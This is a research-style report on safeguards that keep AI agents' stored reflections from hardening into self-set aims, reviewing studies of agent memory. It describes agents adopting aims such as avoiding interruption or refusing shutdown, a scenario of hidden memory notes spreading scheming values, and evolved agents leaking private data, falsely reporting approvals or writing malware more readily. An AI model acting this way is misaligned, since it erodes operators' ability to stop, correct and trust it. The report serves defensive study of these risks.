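# Safeguards that keep an AI agent's reflections from becoming lasting aims of its own

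## How agents write reflections, and how one can become a lasting aim

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other software and reading the results. After a stretch of work, many agents have the model read the records of what happened and write down general conclusions, called reflections, which the program loads into later sessions. An agent that was delayed by a faulty test suite, for example, can then avoid the same delay next time. Most reflections concern the work, such as which command fails, which file holds the settings or what a customer prefers. Others concern what the agent is like or what it ought to protect. These can stay in storage for months and shape tasks unrelated to the one that prompted them, so the agent can end up with a lasting goal that no user or operator gave it.

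Developers have five main ways to keep reflections from becoming lasting aims. They can limit what a reflection may be about, ban statements about the agent itself, link each conclusion to the work behind it, let old conclusions expire, and review conclusions before or after storage. All five involve a tradeoff, because the notes that might contain an unwanted aim also contain the lessons that make the agent better at its job. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether any of them stops an agent from forming its own aims, so the evidence for each comes mostly from research done for other purposes.

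### Why a language model needs notes

Training leaves a language model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. Its output then depends on those weights and the text it is given. When a session ends, the text is gone and the weights are unchanged. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call this statelessness, and they define an agent's memory as an external store between the frozen weights and a changing environment. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase all week. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build the previous Friday.

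Du writes the arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model, which chooses an action a at step t based on the current input x, whatever the reading function R retrieves from the memory store M, and the active goals g. The function U then updates the store using the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. U can summarise, merge and delete entries as well as append them. The two lines form a loop, because the agent's actions affect what is stored and the store influences its later actions.

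The first equation has a separate term for goals, which a user or operator normally sets. In most agents, though, the goals and the retrieved memories reach the model as text in the same prompt. A stored sentence that states a goal can therefore steer the agent's action much as an assigned goal would, even though no one assigned it.

In this report, an episode is one bounded piece of work, such as a task or a session, along with its record of observations and actions. The memory store is the lasting collection of records and reflections that later sessions read from. The reflection pipeline is the series of steps that select records, generate reflections from them, store the reflections and retrieve them into later prompts.

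### The pipeline in Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pipeline. Its small simulated town had twenty-five characters, each driven by the ChatGPT model of the time and meant to behave believably over days. That model is long out of date, but the basic structure of the method still influences newer designs.

The program stores everything a character perceives in a memory stream as plain sentences, such as "Klaus Mueller is writing a research paper" or a note that a desk at the library is free. It prompts the model to rate the importance of each new record from 1, for something like brushing teeth, to 10, for a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning up a room scored 2 and asking a crush out on a date scored 8. When the program later needs memories for a prompt, it ranks all records by the sum of their scores for importance, recency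 and relevance to the current situation, and inserts as many of the top ones as fit.

Reflection starts when the importance scores of the latest events add up to more than 150. That takes about 75 dull events rated 2 but only 19 events rated 8, so an eventful day produces more reflection than a quiet one. The characters reflected two or three times per simulated day.

To choose topics for reflection, the program gives the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer about the subjects in them. For Klaus, a student, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship is with Maria Lopez, a fellow student. The program then searches the whole memory stream with each question, gives the model the matching records, and prompts it for five high-level insights, each citing the numbered records that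 support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores that sentence in the same stream as the observations, with pointers to the cited records, and both are then candidates for the same limited space in later prompts.

Reflections are ordinary records, so later rounds of reflection can draw on them. Park and colleagues describe the result as a tree whose leaves are observations (Klaus reads, Klaus talks to a librarian). The nodes above the leaves are conclusions from those observations, and the higher nodes are conclusions from other conclusions. The top node in their example is what they call Klaus's "self-notion", that he is highly dedicated to research.

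These higher nodes change behaviour. When a user asked who Klaus would like to spend an hour with, the version with only observations picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour Klaus often passes but hardly knows. The version that also had reflections picked Maria, who also spends hours on research. The program uses conclusions about a character in planning too. It writes a paragraph on the character's goals and disposition, includes it in the prompts that plan the day and choose reactions, and lets it change as records accumulate.

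For a simulated townsman, this is the intended result, since a believable student should come to see himself as a researcher. The same method has a side effect when applied to a log of an agent's own work. The agent is a subject of nearly every statement in the log, so a prompt that asks for high-level conclusions about the statements' subjects will tend to produce conclusions about the agent, even if no one intends harm and nothing malfunctions.

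Park and colleagues also saw an agent develop something close to an interest that nobody had assigned. Isabella, a café worker, was planning a party, and other characters suggested additions such as a Shakespeare reading. She rarely refused, although the suggestions did not fit her interests. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The researchers suspected that the model's training towards politeness and cooperation was the cause, and they did not trace the change to any particular reflection.

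### What reflection adds

Park and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the design to see which ones mattered. They let the full system run for two simulated days, then asked each character five questions in each of five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Four versions of each character answered. One had its whole memory, and the others had lost access to reflections, to reflections and plans, or to the entire memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life wrote a fifth set of answers. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay and ranked the five sets from most to least believable. The researchers converted these rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rate players.

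| Condition | Rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

All the pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Removing reflections lowered the score by about three points, and removing plans as well lowered it by little more than one further point. The interviews suggest what reflections added. When asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, Maria without reflections did not know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With reflections, she proposed books or software for mathematical music composition.

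The experiment has two limits. It measured how believable the answers seemed to human judges, not whether an agent completes its tasks. Also, the stripped-down characters had lived through the two days intact and lost access to the memories only for the interview. Re-running the town for each version would have made the simulations diverge and become hard to compare, and the researchers think the true differences are probably larger than the measured ones. Du reports that characters without reflection fell into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues describe no such run.

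*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler method. An agent attempted a task and the attempt was scored. If it failed, a language model wrote a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead, and the note was added to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. In AlfWorld, a set of text-based household chores such as finding a spatula in a drawer, a typical failure was that the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up. Written notes on the mistake removed almost all such cases, and over repeated attempts the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

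Shinn and colleagues also tested how much a written reflection adds to the raw record of an attempt. Using HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they first showed the model its previous attempt, and then added a written reflection on it. The reflection raised that model's accuracy on those questions by a further eight percentage points, so a developer who removes reflections altogether should expect to lose some performance.

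A reflection is much less likely to become a lasting aim in Reflexion than in Generative Agents. Each Reflexion note concerns one failed attempt at one task, the store usually holds one to three notes, and the procedure doesn't build conclusions on earlier conclusions over weeks. The method is still used in this form. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps at most three notes and drops the oldest first. But many designers want lessons that outlast the task. The survey by Luo and colleagues distinguishes reflection, which refines the record of a single attempt, from experience, which extracts general rules from many attempts. This report counts both as reflections. A rule drawn from many attempts is more useful on a new task because it applies more widely, but for the same reason it affects more tasks if it is wrong.

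### When a conclusion becomes an aim

A self-characterization is a stored statement about the agent's own traits, abilities, values, role or goals. A standing self-aim is a narrower kind of stored statement that gives the agent a goal of its own beyond the episode, which no user or operator assigned. "This agent has no access to the billing system" is a self-characterization but not a standing self-aim, because it doesn't give the agent a goal. A user's stored instruction to write all reports in French applies beyond the episode, but it isn't a standing self-aim because the user assigned it.

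An invented example will serve from here on. A company uses a software agent to carry out database migrations, the jobs that move a live database from one structure to another. In three separate episodes something interrupts the agent partway through, and the migration fails. The program then asks the model what it can conclude. It might write any of these:

- **R1:** "migrations fail when interrupted, so save progress every ten minutes"
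- **R2:** "I am an agent that always finishes its work"
- **R3:** "I should make sure I am not interrupted"
- **R4:** "uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service"

R1 contains a claim about migrations and some working advice. The claim may be too general, since another migration tool might recover from an interruption, but an engineer can test it. The advice serves a task that somebody assigned. It also ensures that an operator who stops the agent loses at most ten minutes of work.

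R3 is a clear example of a standing self-aim because it directs the agent to bring something about, applies to every future episode, and nobody asked for it. It comes from the same three failures as R1, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent interruptions instead of preparing for them. Those interruptions include an operator halting a job because it is corrupting data.

R2 and R4 are worded as facts, but an agent can treat them as aims. R2 describes the agent falsely, since the evidence behind it is three jobs that the agent did not finish. When R2 appears in a later prompt, it will work as a standard to live up to, so an agent that reads it at the start of a session has some reason to press on when it ought to stop and ask. R4 does not mention the agent. It could appear in any operations manual, and it is roughly true as a remark about customers and uptime. But a model that reads it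 while deciding whether to accept a shutdown may take it as a reason to refuse, and R4 then has the same effect as R3 without using the word "I". Whether R4 counts as an aim depends on what the agent does with it, so it is the hardest of the four to classify from the text alone.

The pipeline could produce all four from the same records. Asking what keeps going wrong with migrations leads to R1, and asking what kind of agent this is leads towards R2. If a later round retrieves R2 together with the three failures, the agent has most of what it needs to write R3 and add R4 as the general principle.

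Once R3 is stored, it may be hard to dislodge. Du describes a self-reinforcing error in reflective memory, in which an agent wrongly concludes that a software call always fails, stops making it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. An agent that avoids interruptions likewise never learns that they do little harm when its progress is saved.

### The argument that a rare disposition can spread

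Anyone who reads the store can see R3. A more serious worry is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the overseers did not intend. A standing self-aim need not involve scheming, and a model could scheme without any memory. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, connects the two.

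Mallen starts from a model that, when deployed, behaves well or schemes only occasionally. His example is an AI that in some contexts objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing significant about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note into a memory bank that humans cannot read, so that later sessions will be more inclined to act on the objection. As later sessions read the note, the concern could grow into a motive for taking power over the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data of future models.

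The argument depends on which values get written down. A session with long-term goals has a reason to influence later sessions, because they can advance those goals, while a session with no stake in the future has no particular reason to. Notes that promote long-term, influence-seeking values should therefore be more common in the store than the underlying disposition is among sessions. Even if such notes are rare, the store is likely to contain one after enough sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a thousand writes such a note and nobody removes it. After five thousand sessions, the chance that the store contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about whether later sessions would act on the note, which this calculation does not address.

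If Mallen is right, tests before release would not be enough. Auditors might never see the rare disposition, and they could not easily reproduce a memory store built up over a deployment much larger than their testing budget. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and said there were no clear concrete examples. He also said it was unclear whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared working documents, or continued training on recent work.

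*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* was also posted on the Alignment Forum, where a commenter thought the danger was smaller than the post implied. The commenter argued that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than the selection pressure a model faces in training, so if training did not produce a power-seeking model, selection among memories probably will not either. Notes that help quickly should also crowd out notes whose benefits come later, so the memories that spread in the near term should be ones that encourage sloppy work or gaming evaluations. The commenter also doubted that, with the weights fixed, anyone could find a text memory that turned the models of the day into schemers, even with a search far more adversarial than ordinary use.

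The reply was that the goal could come from a very ambitious task, or from reflection and deliberation, rather than from selection, and that work in deployment persists in a way that training exercises do not, so the conduct of later sessions matters to the current project. The commenter granted that thinking about long-term consequences comes more naturally in deployment but still expected text memories to be mostly harmless. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) later described the deliberation route in more detail. In its scenario, a future research system called Agent-0 needs long-term memory to learn new topics over months, and the same memory changes its propensities, sometimes because it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. This too is a scenario with no experiment behind it, but it illustrates that the developer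 cannot simply remove the memory, because the work depends on it.

The commenter's objection seems strong against hidden, patient power-seeking in plain text notes, but much weaker against R3. An agent that avoids interruptions may well finish more migrations, so a system that keeps memories associated with success would tend to keep R3 for its short-term results. This can happen without the agent hiding anything or planning for its successors, as long as a summarising step turns three failed jobs into a sentence about the agent and a store keeps supplying that sentence.

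## What experiments show about stored experience changing an agent's conduct

A reflection such as R3 ("I should make sure I am not interrupted") becomes a lasting aim only if the agent writes into its store an aim that nobody assigned, and then behaves differently in later sessions because the text is there. No published experiment appears to follow one sentence through both steps. One recent simulation recorded what agents write about themselves when they are free to revise those descriptions. Three other studies measured how stored experience changes what agents do.

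### Agents that could rewrite their own profiles

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated desert where they lost water every turn and died if they ran out. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each played a character, from a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying to a raider who despises mercy. Each agent had two profiles listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original profile never changed, while the current one began as a copy that the agent could edit whenever it reflected. The program showed the model both profiles before every action.

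As in Generative Agents, reflection began when the importance scores of new memories added up to a set threshold. The program then prompted the model to draw higher-level conclusions and decide whether its identity should change. The prompt included a note that most reflections change nothing.

Ng and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold by running the simulation for 40 turns at each of three settings. At a threshold of 40, five of the 25 agents changed their profiles. At 80, two did, and at 150 only one did. The average turn of the first change rose from 18.6 to 27 to 35. Most of this difference arises because a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect within 40 turns. Still, the results suggest that a developer can make such changes rarer by having the agent reflect less often. But with one run per setting and eight changed profiles among 75, the experiment provides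 little evidence about whether the threshold affects what the changes contain.

In an earlier pilot of nine runs, each lasting up to 300 turns with a threshold of 60, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to hide a will to power behind spiritual language. Hale, a water trader described in his original profile as allergic to charity, revised his profile five times in one run without completing a single trade. He coined "search-theater" for looking as if he was searching, and eventually described himself as capable of self-deception.

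Many of these changes were restraints, but few protected anyone else. In one pilot run, the seven most ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but a net of only one that protects others. In the threshold experiment, the same characters gained two protective boundaries at each of the lower settings and none at the highest.

Seraveth's new boundary fits much of the definition of a standing self-aim, because it applies to every later turn and nobody assigned it. Its form is closer to R3 than most of what the other three studies recorded, although its content is harmless and perhaps welcome. However, the designers had invited it. They told each agent that revising itself was its own choice, and displaying two versions of the self side by side may suggest that a change is due. The database migration agent would receive no such invitation. The experiment therefore shows that a model will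 write lasting commitments when it has a place to put them, but it does not show whether a model would do so from an ordinary log of work.

Ng and colleagues also caution that the model's training towards helpfulness, or the moral tone of a desert survival story, could account for the restraints. They have not yet run the comparison without assigned characters that would help to separate these explanations. They also note that sorting the boundaries into categories relied partly on one person's judgement, and that the sample was biased because only agents that lived long enough could reflect. Hale, for example, died before reflecting in six of his nine runs.

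### Changed words and changed actions

An agent can revise its description of itself and go on acting as before. Researchers could use the desert simulation to check for this. Its rules did not enforce the boundaries, so a character who had renounced violence could still attack, and the program logged every action. Ng and colleagues did not test whether the revisions predicted later conduct, and they warn against treating an edited profile as evidence of a stable change in values. The edited text was included in every later prompt, so it could have affected what the agent did, but the size of any effect is unknown.

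Conduct can also change when nobody has asked the agent to describe itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the agent spent three rounds on 50 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious code, with and without the distilled strategies in its prompt. In a third version, they kept the strategies but told the model that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently.

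| Measure | No stored strategies | Stored strategies | Stored strategies with "reference only" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Software bugs fixed | 46% | 60% | 60% |

The agent refused 87 of 160 requests, down from 159, and fixed 30 bugs instead of 23, though the model's weights had not changed. It had become less cautious and accepted many requests it would previously have turned down, but it still acted only on request and had not acquired an aim of writing malware.

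Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. A long block of coding advice may also make any request that follows look like another coding job, whatever the advice contains. A control with neutral text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. The effect also appeared in an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a different memory design. With memory built up on programming exercises, its refusal rate for the malicious requests fell from 46.3 per cent to 11.9 per cent.

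### Rules learned from rewarded shortcuts

The same researchers tested whether an agent would copy shortcuts that had earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In one service case's history, refunds had satisfied customers 99.5 per cent of the time, and explaining the shop's policy had satisfied them 2 per cent of the time. When a new customer asked only what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had scored well before.

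Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe in this sense, compared with none when the models had no memory. The models differed widely. In one of three runs, an automated judge counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 from GPT-5 and 39 out of 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "reference only" instruction reduced the average to 51.4 per cent.

These failures come from overgeneralized rules. After a refund calmed one angry customer, the agent answered every question with a refund. It was pursuing an existing target too far, since the simulated business measured success by customer satisfaction. In justifying the refund, the agent wrote that its "primary directive" was to achieve a successful interaction. That sounds like an aim of its own, but the remark was part of a single reply, and no reflection pipeline saved it for later sessions.

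Claude Sonnet 4 followed the bad precedent in all ten service cases of that run but in none of the ten finance cases. In one finance case, it refused to help a user steal from a grandmother's retirement account. Shao and colleagues think that obviously serious situations activate a model's safety training, which overrides the learned habit. If so, an agent may resist R3 and R4 less than their consequences warrant, because avoiding interruptions looks like ordinary good practice.

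Handwritten histories with success rates of 99.5 per cent are extreme, so the researchers also let an agent build up its own experience over 100 rounds with simulated customers, giving it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its conduct held steady until it collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was one run in one setting, but an auditor who examined the agent at round 50 would have found little sign of the problem, which somewhat supports Mallen's worry about relying on tests before release.

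### Evolved agents and their unevolved twins

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, used more recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) and a more realistic job. Their agent was a personal assistant to a fictional woman, Alice Chen, with access to 89 files of her emails, calendars, finances and health records. It first carried out everyday tasks and received feedback on whether it had completed them. In response, it could rewrite its instruction files, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, depending on the run. The researchers then stopped further updates and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely or unsafely. An otherwise identical agent that had never updated itself attempted the same tasks.

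The evolved agents completed 47.2 per cent of these later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the twins. They also committed safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins committed none. The twins' zero is largely a product of the method, because an automated search rewrote each task prompt up to five times, looking for versions on which the evolved agent failed and the twin stayed safe. The results show that a search can find such cases, but not how often they would arise in normal use.

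In a less selective count, which covers every candidate task the search tried, the evolved agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32 per cent) and the twins in 833 (about 24 per cent). The difference is statistically significant, but it may still overstate the difference in everyday use because the search was designed to widen it.

After working on benefits paperwork, an assistant running on Grok 4.3 saved a rule that all such output must include Alice's member ID, group number and employer, and called it "a permanent standing instruction". Later the researchers asked it for a casual note telling a friend that Alice might be late for dinner, and its reply included her bank account number. The request had asked for identifiers and banking details, so the rule was not the only pressure to disclose them, but the twin withheld them when given the same request.

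Another assistant, running on Kimi K2.5, had stored guidance to assume standard delegation thresholds where approval was needed. It later wrote in a message about a vendor that internal approvals were complete. A third assistant wrote itself a skill for recovering a task it had lost track of, with an instruction to reconstruct the task from any available evidence and not to ask the user.

All three updates outlast the episode that produced them, and nobody assigned them in such broad terms. They are better described as overgeneralized rules than as standing self-aims, because each serves the user's apparent wish for complete or fast work. But the second and third have nearly the same effect as R3. An agent that assumes approval and does not ask questions removes two points at which a person could stop it, even though its store contains nothing about avoiding interruption.

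Failure rates varied with where the experience was stored, from 37.1 per cent for updates to memory and 38.8 per cent for instruction files to 55.8 per cent for tools and skills. A safeguard that inspects only written memories would therefore miss the kind of update that failed most often. Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the model's reasoning before it answered. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It did worst on tools and skills, where the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is at fault.

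The twins had none of the evolved agent's updates, so the comparison cannot show which update caused a failure. Das and colleagues point out that identifying the cause would require two agents that differ in a single update. R3 could be tested the same way, by giving two copies of the migration agent identical stores, adding R3 to one of them, and trying to interrupt both.

### Biased memories and warnings in the prompt

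The simplest way to keep stored text from misleading an agent is to warn the agent about it. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models. Another model wrote the memory entries, some correct and some misleading, and the researchers checked them by hand. The misleading entries were mostly accurate but incomplete. One, for example, recorded that coffee had relieved a headache but didn't mention when drinking it would be unwise. The test had 108 requests for advice on subjects such as health, money and privacy, and 83 workflow tasks that involved tools such as email. Each case ran for three rounds, and after each round the program added the agent's response to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

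The rates of unsafe responses that Xie and colleagues list for each model average about 76, 80 and 80 per cent over the three rounds without biased feedback, and 75, 85 and 88 per cent with it. By the third round, biased praise had added about eight percentage points. The averages in their text differ for two of the six figures: 75 per cent for the second round without biased feedback and 72 per cent for the first round with it.

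As a baseline, Xie and colleagues reran some of the models without any memory. On the requests for advice, the unsafe rate dropped sharply. In the first round, it was 27.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory and 67 per cent with the contaminated memory. On the workflow tasks, memory made almost no difference to the two models they checked. Qwen3-32B failed 78.3 per cent of the first-round tasks without memory and 77.1 per cent with it. Its failure rate without memory also rose over the three rounds, to 89.2 per cent, which suggests that the later tasks were harder. Misleading memories therefore made the advice considerably less safe, but the workflow results provide little evidence about the effect of memory.

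A warning in the prompt to evaluate retrieved content critically and reject unsafe advice reduced the rate of unsafe advice in the first round from 76.2 to 55.5 per cent. Biased feedback eroded the benefit. By the third round, the rate was 69.6 per cent with that feedback and 54.5 per cent without it. On workflow tasks the warning barely helped, lowering the first-round average from 76 to about 72 per cent.

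Giving the models a tool to correct misleading entries worked better, reducing first-round unsafe advice to about 38 per cent, although the models could also search the web for these requests. The tool probably worked better because a general warning does not supply the missing caveat. An agent told to be careful with the coffee note still has to know what is wrong with it. Shao and colleagues' "reference only" instruction also had a partial effect, and in their small test it did not reduce the number of bugs fixed, so developers have reason to include such a warning but not to depend on it.

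The harm in these tests came from overgeneralized rules and lost caution. The stored entries did not give the agents aims of their own. Because the researchers supplied the initial entries, the results show how agents act on bad memories, not whether they would write them. A memory that was once true can also mislead when it is out of date. Tests of outdated experience address this problem, which is part of the question of when memories should expire.

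### Which links are observed and which are inferred

Researchers have observed agents turning feedback on ordinary work into lasting rules that are too broad, and stored text changing conduct on tasks very different from the ones that produced it. In one case, agents refused to write malware less often after storing lessons from bug fixing. In the desert simulation, agents wrote lasting commitments that no one had assigned, but only after they were invited to revise themselves.

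It is still an inference that an agent doing assigned work would write something like R3 without being invited to, and that later sessions would act on it. The inference is reasonable because R3 would reach the model through the same prompt as the refund statistics and the rule about member IDs. An experiment on restoring an earlier self-description, discussed below with the ban on statements about the agent itself, also bears on this step. None of the four studies tested whether conclusions built on earlier conclusions, as R3 is built on R2, drift towards aims over many rounds.

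R3 might be less dangerous to store than R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service"). If models resist a stored habit when a situation is plainly serious, they may also resist an openly self-protective instruction like R3, but accept R4 as routine operational advice. Most of the measured harm came from statements like R4, which were about the work but overgeneralized. A filter that checks only for declared aims would miss them, so the breadth of a reflection matters as well as its subject.

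## Limiting reflections to claims about the task and the world

A developer can guard against both overgeneralized rules and declared aims by limiting what a reflection may claim and, separately, where later sessions may use it.

### Permitted claims and places of use

To limit content, the developer gives the model a short list of claim types that it may store. Three types cover most of what an agent learns from its work:

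- what happened ("the connection dropped and the migration failed")
- what causes what in this environment ("a migration fails if the connection drops before it finishes")
- which method worked under which conditions ("copying the tables in batches worked while the database was busy")

Goals, duties and verdicts on the agent's character fit none of these types, so the program should not store them.

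*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, defines the scope of a stored item as the users, tasks, tools, times or groups for which it may be used. A reflection with acceptable content can still have too wide a scope. The member-ID rule in SEABench, for example, was ordinary advice about benefits paperwork, but the assistant could also read it while writing to Alice Chen's friend.

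A fixed form can carry both limits. For the database migration agent, one record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Cause |
| Claim | A migration that stops partway fails |
| Conditions | Migration tool version 4.2, with no saved progress |
| Place of use | Migration jobs in the billing repository |

The conditions show the model when the claim is true, and the place of use determines when the program loads the record. Ordinary code can enforce the place of use by comparing it with the current repository and job type, and withholding the record from the model if they don't match. Code can also reject a record with a missing field or an unknown type. But it cannot check whether a sentence labelled "cause" really describes one, so the limit on content depends on how well a model follows its instructions.

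The program should also fill in where each reflection applies, based on the episode that produced it, rather than leave this to the model, which might enter "all tasks". Later summaries could still widen that scope. Ding and colleagues list "scope non-expansion" among five properties that an agent's memory should preserve. For reflections, this would mean that a record merged from several others applies only where the originals did.

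### A memory with separate fields and writers

Yu, Yao and colleagues describe a detailed recent design in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026). Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, returns an agent's environment to an earlier saved state when an attempt goes wrong, but keeps notes on the abandoned attempt. The notes have four fields:

| Field | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
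| Task objective | The goal of the task | Nobody, once the task starts |
| Environment model | Observed facts, possibilities ruled out, and what each action requires | A reviewer, which adds entries |
| Attempt history | Milestones that earlier attempts reached | A "reflection patcher", which adds entries |
| Failure analysis | Why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions | The patcher, which replaces it after each rollback |

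The acting agent cannot write to any of these fields. It can only request a rollback and give a reason, and the reviewer may refuse. The reviewer and patcher are the same language model, called separately with different instructions.

This arrangement protects the assigned goal, since no reflection can edit the task objective. But the agent receives all four fields in one prompt, so a sentence in the environment model that reads like a goal could still steer the agent.

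The instructions also restrict what the reviewer and patcher may write. Only executed actions and the observations they returned count as evidence, so the notes cannot record a plan as something that happened. The patcher must name the condition behind every failure, because an unqualified "X does not work" will lead the next attempt to avoid X everywhere. The patcher may not claim that a task is impossible or that a search was exhaustive, and it may not write instructions for the next attempt. This last rule would exclude R3 ("I should make sure I am not interrupted").

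Yu and colleagues tested the method on the AlfWorld household chores, on simulated science tasks in ScienceWorld, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. Compared with using no recovery method, it raised average success across the three from 39.2 to 47.0 per cent with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9 to 69.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, and from 71.9 to 76.5 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B. It also beat the best competing approach on each model by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points.

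Some of that gain comes from undoing mistakes and would remain without the notes. To measure what the notes add, the researchers kept the rollbacks but withheld the notes from the acting agent. Success on ScienceWorld fell from 76.8 to 69.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, from 79.7 to 74.2 with Qwen3.8-27B, and from 36.7 to 35.4 with Qwen3-14B. A memory with no place for new goals can therefore still help an agent considerably.

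The experiments do not show how much the restrictions themselves hurt performance, because no version removed a single field or relaxed a single rule. The nearest comparison is with a system that combined another rollback method with Reflexion's free-form notes. Rollback-Induced Reflection scored 1.8 points higher on one model and 8.2 points higher on another, but the two systems also differ in how they decide when and where to roll back. The notes start afresh with each task, so the results provide little evidence about reflections that last for months.

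One failed run shows how a claim about the world can mislead an agent even in an approved form. The task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The agent picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, and every later attempt to take something returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer had instructions to suspect the agent's own state first, but it blamed the objects and repeatedly recorded that the cloth was "not interactable". A later rollback returned the agent to the start with its hand empty, but the agent picked up the towel again and eventually ran out of steps.

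Yu and colleagues think the false entries discouraged the agent from using the cloth. No aim was involved, but R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service") could lead an agent to rule out a shutdown in much the same way.

### Memory made of causal sentences

An earlier design went further and restricted the form of the sentences. In *CLIN* (2023), Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4 and tested it in ScienceWorld. After each attempt, the model rewrote its memory as a list of sentences in two patterns, "X is necessary to Y" and "X does not contribute to Y", where X and Y concerned actions. For example, opening the fridge is necessary to access the apple juice. The model used "may" for uncertain claims and "should" for more confident ones.

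Over repeated attempts at the same tasks, CLIN outscored Reflexion by 23 points on a scale of 100. CLIN's memory can't explain the whole gap, because CLIN scored 48.6 on its first attempt, before it had learned anything, compared with Reflexion's 39.4. Much of that initial advantage came from a component that chose a subgoal before each action.

In a better test of the restriction, Majumder and colleagues let the model write free-form advice instead of the causal sentences, and the average score fell by about six points. A model may write more useful notes when it has to connect an action to a result than when it can offer any advice. The experiment used a single model from 2023, and newer models may need less help with the form of their notes.

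CLIN also shows why a causal claim needs conditions. Before the agent entered a new environment, the model merged memories from earlier environments into broader statements. For example, a sentence about heating water in a metal pot with a lighter became one about heating a substance with any heat source. The broader memories raised the average first-attempt score from 48.6 to 52.7 in new environments. They raised it by 13 points on new tasks in a familiar environment, although the researchers had chosen related pairs of tasks, such as boiling and freezing.

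The averages hide some large losses. On one pick-and-place task, the first-attempt score in new environments fell from 92.5 to 59.2. When the agent had to boil gallium, which requires an oven or blast furnace, it kept retrieving the claim that activating the stove should be necessary to boil a substance. Its memory also contained advice to try another heat source if the first was too weak, but it did not retrieve that advice. Limiting the stove claim to the substances the agent had boiled might have avoided this.

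### What a narrow scope would lose

Tightly limiting where a lesson applies has a drawback, because general lessons often help an agent more than detailed records do. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model extract strategies from both successful and failed tasks. Each lesson was stored with a title and a one-sentence description, but no field for where it applied. They compared these lessons with two more detailed kinds of memory, raw records of past attempts and step-by-step routines taken from successful ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

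| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Raw records | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| General lessons | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

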